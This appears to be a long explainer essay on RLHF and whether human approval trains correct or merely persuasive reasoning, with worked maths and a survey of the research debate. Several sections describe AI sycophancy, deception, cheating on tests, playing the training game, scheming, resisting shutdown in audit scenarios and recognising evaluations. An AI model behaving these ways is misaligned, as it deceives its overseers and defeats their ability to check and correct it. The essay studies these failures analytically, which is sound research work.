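# Can human feedback train AI systems to reason correctly, or only plausibly?

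## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Engineers use it where they cannot specify what makes an output good. Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, for example, but most people can read two and pick the better one. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Companies still use it in training language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

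When people judge a model's reasoning, they sometimes approve arguments that are wrong. Training on their approval might produce a model that reasons correctly, or one whose reasoning only looks correct to the people who check it. Researchers disagree about which happens and under what conditions, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the training procedure.

### From comparisons to a score

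Engineers begin by training a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The model can then continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the rest of the standard recipe into three steps. First, engineers fine-tune the model on example questions and answers until it replies to a question instead of extending it. Next, they collect human comparisons of the model's outputs and fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

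An invented case makes this concrete. A shop raises a price by 20 per cent and then cuts it by 20 per cent. How does the final price compare with the original? The model has no single fixed reply to this. It gives every possible output some probability, and researchers call the model, seen this way, a policy. Suppose engineers sample three outputs:

- Output A: "4 per cent lower, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96."
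- Output B: "Unchanged. The rise and the cut are the same size, so they cancel."
- Output C: a long numbered derivation, neatly laid out, which arrives at 40 per cent lower.

A grader, the person who judges the outputs, usually looks at two side by side and picks one. In some interfaces, graders instead mark a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but trainers often discard the strength of the preference. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale but reduced each mark to a choice between the two outputs before fitting the reward model.

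Comparison is popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. But Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. When both answers are wrong, the grader should still choose the better one, and the record of that choice looks exactly like the record of a choice in which the right answer won.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer, so that it puts out a single number where the original would put out the next token. Engineers fit it with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

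P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is the probability that a grader picks A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two outputs. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 50 per cent. If A leads by one point, P is about 73 per cent, and if A leads by three points, it is about 95 per cent. P depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

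Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the graders' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected output has the higher score. If 73 out of 100 hurried graders prefer "they cancel" (B) to the correct answer (A), a well-fitted reward model scores B one point above A, because the calculation uses only the graders' choices and not whether either answer is true.

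The formula also assumes that people's choices reflect one hidden score. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), a theoretical paper, calls this an "implicit reward oracle". But people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

### What the training maximises

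Once the reward model is trained, engineers use it to score the policy's outputs on many prompts, then adjust the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard setup scores each output only as a whole, so if a ten-step argument has a mistake in step four, its score doesn't show where the mistake is.

The adjustment has a brake on it. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

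where x is a prompt, y an output and r(x, y) the reward model's score for that output to that prompt. The symbol π stands for the policy in training, and π_ref for a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start. E means the average over prompts and over outputs sampled from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref: sample outputs from π, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that π gives each output and the probability that π_ref gave it, and average. The result is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows large when π often produces text that π_ref would hardly ever have produced. Finally β (beta) is a positive number that engineers choose, and it sets the price of moving away from the start.

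The brake is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert lists symptoms of training that has gone too far, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in wildly wrong answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that the best possible policy, π\*, gives to output y for prompt x. It equals the old probability times exp(score/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible outputs, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

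The derivation starts by writing out the divergence, which turns the objective into the average of r − β · log(π/π_ref) over outputs from π. Dividing by −β turns maximising this into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving r/β inside the logarithm as exp(r/β), then adding and subtracting log Z, turns that average into the divergence between π and π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, minus log Z. Dividing by Z makes π_ref · exp(r/β) a proper probability distribution, and log Z does not depend on π, so only the divergence needs to be minimised. A divergence is never below zero and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z.

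To see how strong the effect can be, suppose the three outputs about the shop are the only possible ones, with starting shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 3.

| Output | Starting share | Score | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | 1 | 28% | 7% |
| B (plausible, wrong) | 30% | 2 | 38% | 27% |
| C (neat layout, absurd answer) | 10% | 3 | 34% | 66% |

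The model was right most of the time before training, but after perfectly successful training it is right only 7 per cent of the time. Swapping the scores of A and C raises the correct answer's share to 93 per cent at β = 0.5. The procedure makes the highest-scoring answer more likely, and it works equally well whether that answer is right or wrong.

The formula multiplies old shares, so an output with a starting share of exactly zero stays at zero. Taken literally, this means RLHF can only re-weight outputs the starting policy could already produce. I would not rely too heavily on this conclusion, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, and companies run many rounds of training, each of which may start from the result of the last.

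 That makes the limit a matter of degree.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023. It rearranges the solution to express an output's score in terms of the ratio of its new share to its old one, puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Z(x) cancels because the formula depends only on gaps between scores. The policy still learns from the same human choices, including any mistakes in them.

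### Correctness, approval and score

The shop example contains three quantities that are easy to confuse: correctness (whether the output is right), approval (whether graders choose it), and the score the reward model gives it. Of the three, training acts only on the score.

Output B is a plausible error, a wrong output that a grader is likely to approve, and the graders preferred it to the right answer. The reward model can also give a high score to an output that graders would not approve, such as output C. Any grader who read C would reject a fall of 40 per cent. But suppose no grader ever compared an output like C with anything, and long numbered answers usually won the comparisons they did make. The reward model would then give C a high score for its layout.

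More data closes only one of these gaps. With a million more comparisons from the same graders, some involving outputs like C, the reward model would learn that people reject C. Those comparisons would also give stronger evidence that people prefer B to A, but they would not reveal the error in B. Finding that error requires a gold label (the best available verdict on whether an output is correct) from a source other than the graders' first impression.

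Goodhart's law underlies both gaps. Named after the economist Charles Goodhart, it is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Approval may be a decent guide to correctness among the outputs a model produces before training. Training then pushes the model towards outputs that score well, and some of those score well for reasons unrelated to being right. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

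### What "correct reasoning" can mean

When an output contains an argument, whether the answer is correct and whether the argument is valid are separate questions. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. Dividing the top and bottom by 16 gives the same answer by a valid argument.

Now suppose a language model writes out the division by 16 correctly. The answer is right and the argument is valid. But the model may have reached 1/4 because the original fraction appeared with that value many times in its training text, and added the division afterwards as a suitable explanation. In that case, the written argument does not reflect how the model reached the answer.

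These senses of "correct reasoning" need different checks. An answer key is enough to check whether the answer is right. Lambert notes that a reward model trained only on final answers does not capture errors in the reasoning, so the crossed-out sixes would earn full marks. Someone who reads line by line can judge whether the argument is valid, and developers can reward individual steps on that basis (process supervision). But reading alone cannot show whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Graders approve only the written derivation, so training on their approval rewards clear derivations however the model reached the answer.

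### Where the feedback comes from

Much of the data comes from paid annotators. A company agrees on detailed instructions with a supplier and receives comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert says a smaller contract, worth roughly $500,000, runs for about six weeks. Annotators work through long series of examples, and their standards can shift as they go. Lambert also says it is unclear whether they follow the instructions or their own values.

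Experts are scarcer than annotators, and suppliers need weeks of notice for work in mathematics or coding. Developers increasingly reserve human effort for tasks at the edge of what models can do. An expert may catch a mistake that an annotator would miss, at least in the expert's own field and with time to check.

Users also give feedback, by clicking thumbs up or down or by choosing between two replies. Asking for a new reply or closing the tab is an indirect sign of displeasure. Users know what they wanted from the answer, while a paid annotator has to guess. But they often asked because they did not know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether it is right.

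Human feedback does not change a model when it is given. When a user writes "no, the price is 4 per cent lower", the correction becomes part of the text that the model continues, and the next reply may well be right. But the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the model can repeat the mistake when asked the same question in a new conversation. The correction has a lasting effect only if the developer later adds it to a training set. Some applications use their users' preferences to train models, while others use them only to compare models.

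### From Atari games to 2026

Training AI systems on human judgements predates chatbots. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions one after another, and the agent learned from a model of their scores. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead had people choose between short clips of an agent playing Atari games. A second model predicted a reward from those choices, and the agent trained on that reward. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to text summaries.

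Ouyang and colleagues (2022), at OpenAI, then used this method to make a general model follow instructions. They trained their system, InstructGPT, in three steps that others copied, using about 10,000 example answers, then comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

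By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. Language models now write most of the example answers. They also do much of the judging, because a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's comparison costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model applies them to pairs of outputs. Other developers have a model grade each output against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. For mathematics and code, developers rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which come from mechanical checks such as comparing an output with a known answer or running a test suite. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on such problems and added reward models of general preference in the final stage.

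Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI judges is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. For reasoning, the claim that human data has little bias is doubtful. Averaging over many graders reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a misconception that most of them share, and Lambert's list of problems in human data includes a preference for long answers and for agreement with the user (sycophancy).

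Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known. He adds that the large companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and that no developers have released an open model with both fully open human preference data and an account of how they collected it. He says preference training mainly improves style and qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability, while verifiable rewards are used in domains where a machine can check the result. If he is right, human approval has the most influence in domains with no answer key to reveal the graders' mistakes.

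## The case that feedback can teach correct reasoning

Some of the people who developed RLHF expect it to produce models that reason better than their graders. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on Atari games, holds a version of this view. So does Jan Leike, who worked on the same experiments, later led alignment research at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic. Much of the debate is about whether AI systems could take over alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), because nobody has an answer key for it.

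### Judging and producing

The central claim is that "evaluation is easier than generation," as Leike (2022) wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. If the same holds for reasoning, a grader can reward a model for reasoning that the grader couldn't produce.

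Factorisation is a clear case where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose a model has to write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. A person trying one prime after another needs 23 divisions to reach the answer, 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method can find the factors on ordinary computers in a practical amount of time, while the multiplication still takes an instant.

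A grader who multiplies each pair never approves a wrong one, so the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that graders judge correct) is zero. Training on this grader's approval favours right answers, as long as the model sometimes produces one.

If the model instead claims that 8,051 is prime, the grader has to find a factor such as 83 to refute it, which is the work the model was supposed to do. A long informal argument is usually closer to this case. For example, a forty-step argument that a new bridge will relieve a town's traffic might count the same group of drivers twice at step 23. Before approving the argument, the grader has to check all forty steps, and the bad one reads as smoothly as the rest. Most readers would see the mistake if somebody pointed it out, but would have trouble finding it themselves.

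Leike himself discusses a primality example. He argues that people can learn how statistical tests for primes work and accept their results as evidence, but that graders should reject the model's work if it has only an intuition that a number is prime, even though the intuition may be right. This rule protects correctness but sacrifices some usefulness, and it seems sensible for deciding whether to rely on a piece of research. It fits the standard training procedure less well, because graders have to choose between two outputs even if neither offers any evidence.

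Leike's best evidence on whether research is more like factorising or the bridge argument comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, and on accepting the highest-rated papers 94 per cent of the time.

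Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so the 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Both committees may also like the same flawed paper, so their agreement doesn't show that they are correct. The figures do show that reviewers pick up some real signal in about a hundredth of the time the authors spent, but not how often that signal matches the truth. Leike concedes that outsiders find research notoriously hard to evaluate and that a lot of low-quality work gets funded. In an interview with 80,000 Hours he made the claim only for "a lot of tasks that we care about", though he counted alignment research among them. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check from conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate.

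Mistakes in a trained model's output are also more likely to be ones that graders miss than honest mistakes in a human author's paper, because training has selected the output for winning approval. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who doubts the optimistic view, argues that only a tiny fraction of all possible ten-page proposals that look good are good, so a process that selects only for looking good will almost always choose a bad one.

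Christiano replies that, by the same count, nearly all of human researchers' persuasive proposals would be worthless, and they aren't. He also objects that the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill, which ought to matter a great deal. This seems right, though incomplete. Wentworth responds to the comparison with human researchers that people can examine the thinking behind their own proposals, so they don't have to judge them by appearance alone.

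Christiano concedes, however, that in a short evaluation, fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work. He thinks good work rapidly becomes easier only when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are looking for flaws. So the argument depends heavily on who the grader is and how much time they have. It applies better to a team of experts who spend a month on one proposal than to an annotator working through a weekly batch of comparisons.

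Leike has accepted a similar limit. He doubts that unaided people will be able to tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad ones, and says that plain RLHF would be enough if they could. He relies on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Even that claim may fail for outputs designed to deceive. One of his examples is training code in which a malicious system has planted a flaw by controlling only the source of randomness. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it.

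### Random mistakes and shared ones

Graders make many mistakes even on tasks they can judge. The optimistic reply is that mistakes made at random cancel out over many judgements. Suppose nine graders each judge whether an answer is correct, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(9−k), summed over k = 5 to 9

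C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k graders are right. The five terms are about 0.172, 0.267, 0.267, 0.156 and 0.040, which add up to 0.90. The majority vote of nine mediocre graders is therefore wrong only 10 per cent of the time, and with 101 graders the error falls almost to zero.

If the graders shared a bias, each could still be right 70 per cent of the time overall. For example, each might be right 85 per cent of the time on four tasks in five, but only 10 per cent of the time on the rest, which contain a trap like the price rise and cut that seem to cancel. Their mistakes would still be independent within each kind of task.

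| | One grader | Majority of nine | Ever more graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 70% | 90% | towards 100% |
| Shared bias: ordinary tasks | 85% | 99% | towards 100% |
| Shared bias: trap tasks | 10% | 0.1% | towards 0% |
| Shared bias: all tasks | 70% | 80% | towards 80% |

Adding graders can't raise the total above 80 per cent. On the trap tasks, it makes things worse, because the vote overrides the few correct judgements that might have warned somebody.

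Developers seldom collect nine opinions on the same pair of outputs, but a reward model has a similar effect because it pools many comparisons of the same kind. If graders prefer the right answer to the wrong one 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the right answer log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(0.85/β). A model that starts at even odds is then right 84 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. So a model can become more reliable than any of its graders without anyone checking the answers against a key.

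On the trap tasks, the wrong answer leads by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. From the same even start and at β = 0.5, training reduces the right answer's probability to about 1 per cent, so the process that corrects random mistakes makes shared ones worse.

Experiments on image recognition support the idea that models can learn correct answers from unreliable feedback. Neural networks trained on handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every correct one still perform well, as long as the correct label is at least slightly more common than the most common wrong one. The argument for human feedback depends on that condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to align AI through human feedback, objects that human raters make systematic errors, regular and predictable enough for a model to learn.

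Lambert's rule of thumb about human data would address the objection when the errors are slips of attention or misread questions, but an argument that misleads one careful reader will often mislead others too.

Recruiting graders with different backgrounds can reduce the number of errors they share. This helps when graders err in opposite directions, as with political leanings, but not when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. Replacing people with several AI models doesn't reliably make the errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures differed.

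### Starting from an honest model

Both arguments need graders who can judge the output at least slightly better than chance. In the post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (24 February 2025), Josh Clymer tries to rely on a weaker assumption. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Wentworth's worry, which he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out," that people who train an AI to do research they can't do themselves will get their own bad opinions back. Clymer grants that grading may not help much. He recalls how confused people were in 2021 about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how fast AI would take off, though both made reasonable points.

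He proposes grading how an agent improves its beliefs instead of whether it reaches the grader's own conclusion. Developers would give agents research questions and score the agents on, for example, how they update on evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal.

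Developers would train several agents this way under slightly different conditions. For an important decision, such as whether to release a model, they would have the agents do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then combine the agents' answers. Clymer compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who nudge a stone that is already gliding rather than carry it to the target.

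The agents have to keep reasoning correctly when their work becomes too hard for people to grade. Clymer divides this into two problems. The first is whether the agents' abilities will carry over to harder tasks. He thinks developers should assume they eventually will, because agents whose abilities don't carry over are not yet catastrophically dangerous.

The second question is whether the agents will keep reporting what they find. An agent might learn a great deal about the minimum wage and then tell politicians whatever suits the prevailing ideology. That would be consistent with its training, which rewarded it for seeming reasonable to people.

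Here Clymer relies on his main premise, that the agents are "not egregiously misaligned" at the start, meaning that they work about as earnestly as people do, with perhaps a little sycophancy. They must also stay that way as the work gets harder, possibly by monitoring one another with tools such as lie detectors and correcting any slips. If they do, he argues, the situation is no worse than if people had done the research. Some bias from the graders can remain, since the agents only have to reach better conclusions than people would have without them.

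Clymer finds it plausible that training will produce egregiously sycophantic agents instead unless developers prevent it, and he says that ruling this out still requires research. His argument therefore applies only to models that are honest. Feedback can guide them beyond what their graders know, but their honesty has to come from somewhere else, or at least survive the feedback. One commenter asked whether "truth-seeking", as Clymer uses the word, is part of staying aligned. If it is, his premise already contains much of his conclusion.

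A sharper objection in the comments is that a model trained to look as if it updates its beliefs well will produce work that looks that way, and graders again need time and expertise to tell whether it really does. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle errors will find them, insofar as people can spot the subtle errors the agents make during training. That answer covers only the kinds of error that graders already catch, and the objection was about the kinds they miss.

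The same critic thought Clymer had ignored agents that are neither working in earnest nor deliberately scheming, and whose goals shift with their surroundings. Clymer replied that people's goals shift too, yet human institutions still tend to correct themselves over time. The critic answered that most groups of people assigned a problem as hard as alignment would probably end up doing something else.

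Clymer wants developers to test the method before they trust it. They could leave everything written after 2020 out of an agent's training data, then see whether the agent forecasts better than people do and whether it discovers the key results that major research fields have produced since. Those results could include alignment research from 2020 to 2025.

These are good tests because events and later findings supply the answers, so a persuasive style doesn't help. They mostly measure ability, though, so an agent that reasons well on questions with a definite answer but flatters its readers on other questions could pass them all. Developers would also have to keep every trace of the later results out of the training text, and the tests would cover only the important results that people have already managed to recognise.

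Leike warned against this kind of plan in a 2022 essay. He wrote that developers who rely on generalisation instead of evaluating what their systems do are "flying blind", because they can't tell when it stops working. He wanted every highly capable system to have some chance of human supervision, even after release. So the two optimists disagree about how much a system can learn from feedback without a grader who understands its output. Experiments on how training generalises can partly settle this.

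### Leike's position in 2026

Leike returned to the subject on 22 January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Most of its evidence bears on Clymer's premise that models can start out broadly honest. Early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning had worried him because Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on software tests and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says did not age well.

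He changed his mind mainly because of a measurement called automated auditing. An AI agent tries to make the model being tested misbehave, for example by putting it in a scenario where it can prevent its imminent shutdown only by harming people. A separate model then judges the record. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the Claude models from that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time.

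Anthropic reduced what Leike calls agentic misalignment to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards with fairly simple additions to the training data: example responses, new reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. He considers the audits very imperfect but the best measure available, and says that static tests and users' impressions agree with them. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which might make the results look better than they should. But when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognizing tests, the model also became less misaligned.

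This is evidence that training can change how a model behaves, at least where another model can recognise the bad behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that training can teach a model to make sound long arguments. Other observers in early 2026 were more cautious even about behaviour. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models had become more aligned as they grew more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, blames continuing misbehaviour mainly on how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

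Leike concedes that "We haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", although Anthropic's supervision research concentrated on them for much of 2025. These are roughly what others call hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. He doesn't know why progress has been slow, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help with them.

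He repeated the concession in a comment replying to Jacob Pfau, who had argued that automated research would suffer from correlated errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or of a few similar models, will tend to make the same mistakes. Research also involves fuzzy judgements throughout, including what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, so nobody can isolate them and check them separately. Pfau later co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks.

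Leike replied that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can adjust their instructions when they notice a correlated error. He thinks most of the small judgement calls don't matter much. He adds that, to reach human level, developers can collect data directly from alignment researchers doing the work. The first answer depends on the claim that judging work is easier than producing it, since people can adjust only for errors they notice.

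The essay also suggests ways around the problem. Some parts of alignment research already have a numerical measure of progress, and for other parts a team could write a rubric and refine it as models learn to exploit it. Models that lack research judgement (the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before seeing results) could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones. Leike adds that choosing which ideas to pursue takes up very little of his team's working time. The time spent may understate the importance of these choices, because one bad choice of project can waste months of competent engineering.

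In April 2026 Leike wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He said this was why Anthropic set its automated researcher to work on weak supervision, hoping that progress there would let the researcher take on fuzzier work. In August, researchers at Anthropic tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. They chose the task partly because public benchmarks could measure success.

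## The case that feedback teaches plausible reasoning

Pessimists about human feedback point out that each round of training makes approved outputs more common and rejected ones rarer. Graders reject the errors they notice, so those gradually disappear, but they approve the errors they miss, so those persist or even become more common. After enough rounds, most of the model's remaining mistakes are ones that graders miss, even if it makes far fewer mistakes overall.

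This can happen without anyone intending it. If pupils rewrite an essay until their teacher stops marking it down, the essay may become much better, but the mistakes left in it will be the ones the teacher doesn't notice.

### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose a model's answers to some task are either correct, obviously wrong or plausibly wrong. Graders approve 90 per cent of the correct answers, 20 per cent of the obvious errors and 80 per cent of the plausible errors. For simplicity, assume that the score is the approval rate and that training reaches the exact optimum, where each type of answer's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(score/β). With β = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(4.5), or about 90, for correct answers, exp(1), or about 2.7, for obvious errors, and exp(4), or about 55, for plausible errors.

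| Output | Approval rate | Share before | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 40% | 36.0 | 84% |
| Obvious error | 20% | 50% | 1.4 | 3% |
| Plausible error | 80% | 10% | 5.5 | 13% |

Accuracy doubles, but the false positive rate also rises. Before training, 60 answers in 100 are wrong and graders approve 18 of them, or 30 per cent. Afterwards, 16 in 100 are wrong and graders approve 11 of them, or 68 per cent. The rate rises even though the graders are as careful as before, because training has removed most of the errors they could catch.

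Anyone who relies on approved answers is better off after training, because the share that are wrong has fallen from one in three to one in eight. But human review has become a weaker safeguard, catching 32 per cent of errors instead of 70 per cent. A higher false positive rate therefore doesn't show that training has made a model worse. This matters for interpreting a well-known experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who measured this rate before and after training.

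On a harder task, such as a long argument in an unfamiliar field, the model might be right only 2 per cent of the time, and graders might approve only 60 per cent of its correct answers because the answers are hard to follow. The other approval rates and β stay the same.

| Output | Approval rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Obvious error | 20% | 80% | 18% |
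| Plausible error | 80% | 18% | 79% |

Overall approval rises from 32 to 69 per cent, while accuracy hardly changes. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think training had gone very well.

The difference arises because training multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a plausible error by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the correct answer's approval rate minus the plausible error's. On the easy task the gap is 0.1, so the odds improve from 4 to 1 to about 6.6 to 1, though most of the gain in accuracy comes from making obvious errors rarer. On the hard task the gap is −0.2, and the odds against a correct answer worsen from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1. Accuracy rises slightly only because obvious errors become much rarer. At β = 0.1, which lets training move the model further, approval on this task reaches 79 per cent and accuracy falls to 1.5 per cent, below its starting level.

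The two tasks differ both in how often the model is right at the start and in how readily graders approve a correct answer. Combining each starting point with each approval rate gives these accuracies after training:

| | Graders approve 90% of correct answers | Graders approve 60% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model starts 40% right | 84% | 54% |
| Model starts 2% right | 13% | 3% |

Graders who recognise correct answers more often raise accuracy on the hard task only to 13 per cent. If they also approved only 30 per cent of the plausible errors, accuracy would reach 38 per cent. The outcome depends on how often the model is already right and how well graders can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

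The calculation treats approval rates as fixed, but a real model can change how it presents its answers. It might learn to explain correct arguments clearly enough for graders to follow, or it might learn to make more persuasive errors. Both changes would raise its approval rate, but the calculation can't show which is easier to learn.

### Persuasion and the training game

Paul Christiano expects long, well-informed evaluation to favour good work, but he also wrote one of the best-known early warnings about relying on approval. His 2019 post *What failure looks like* contrasts persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he *should*. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't help in the same way with the second task, because nobody can quickly measure whether Bob reached the right view.

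Christiano lists similar pairs of goals, such as reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. The first goal in each pair is much easier to measure. He thinks machine learning will widen the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and how well we can pursue the others, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Approval in RLHF is also easy to measure. It shows that a grader found an argument convincing, which is closer to persuading Bob to vote a certain way than to helping him decide how to vote.

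In the comments, Christiano described a failure in which the videos people use to judge an AI's work still look fine after things have gone wrong. The facts that would reveal the problem are too complicated for people to understand. He also wrote that people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought such a partial solution would not last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI. His argument depends on people being able to recognise the better system.

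In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, illustrated the difficulty with a story. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no references and no trusted adviser. The child could ask each candidate to explain a strategy and hire the one whose explanation makes the most sense. But Cotra points out that this candidate might have a terrible strategy that sounds good to an eight-year-old, and might even believe in it.

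Cotra calls a candidate who does whatever pleases the child a sycophant, and one with a hidden agenda a schemer. A sycophantic model that gives financial advice might put customers into a Ponzi scheme because the returns look excellent. People would probably notice eventually and penalise the model. She says it is unclear whether the model would then become honest or get better at hiding what it does, and that people might be unable to tell which.

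In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task. Alex learns a great deal about its graders, much as a literature student learns how a professor's politics affect the marks. Where the graders are wrong, Alex gets higher scores by saying what they believe than by telling the truth. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by keeping quiet.

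For example, suppose graders hold the right view on 95 questions in 100. A model that always tells the truth wins approval on 95, while one that says whatever the graders think wins approval on all 100. Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game". More thoughtful graders would make it help less often, but she argues that their remaining errors would still reward it. Honesty can at best tie with this strategy, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could gain by being dishonest.

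The optimists in Cotra's account reply that training doesn't find every strategy that would score well. They expect a model rewarded for honesty on questions people can check to stay honest on questions they can't, because answering honestly is the easiest rule to learn. Cotra thinks it is dangerous to rely on a training method being powerful enough to transform the world but too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more reward. Her argument is weaker if opportunities to gain by dishonesty are rare, because the extra reward is then small and training may hardly ever sample the dishonest answer and reinforce it. She also assumes that the company training the model takes only basic and obvious precautions, which she does not claim is realistic.

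### Research that fails without anyone lying

Cotra's Alex knows the truth but says something else. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) argues that things can go badly wrong without such deceit. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving wrote it at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. The current generation of agents works with people to align the next one. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them.

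Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that research could look convincing and pass human review but be wrong, leading a company to confidently release a dangerous system. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agents might already be scheming and sabotage the work, or nobody might find a way to align the next generation, though in that case people would at least know they had failed.

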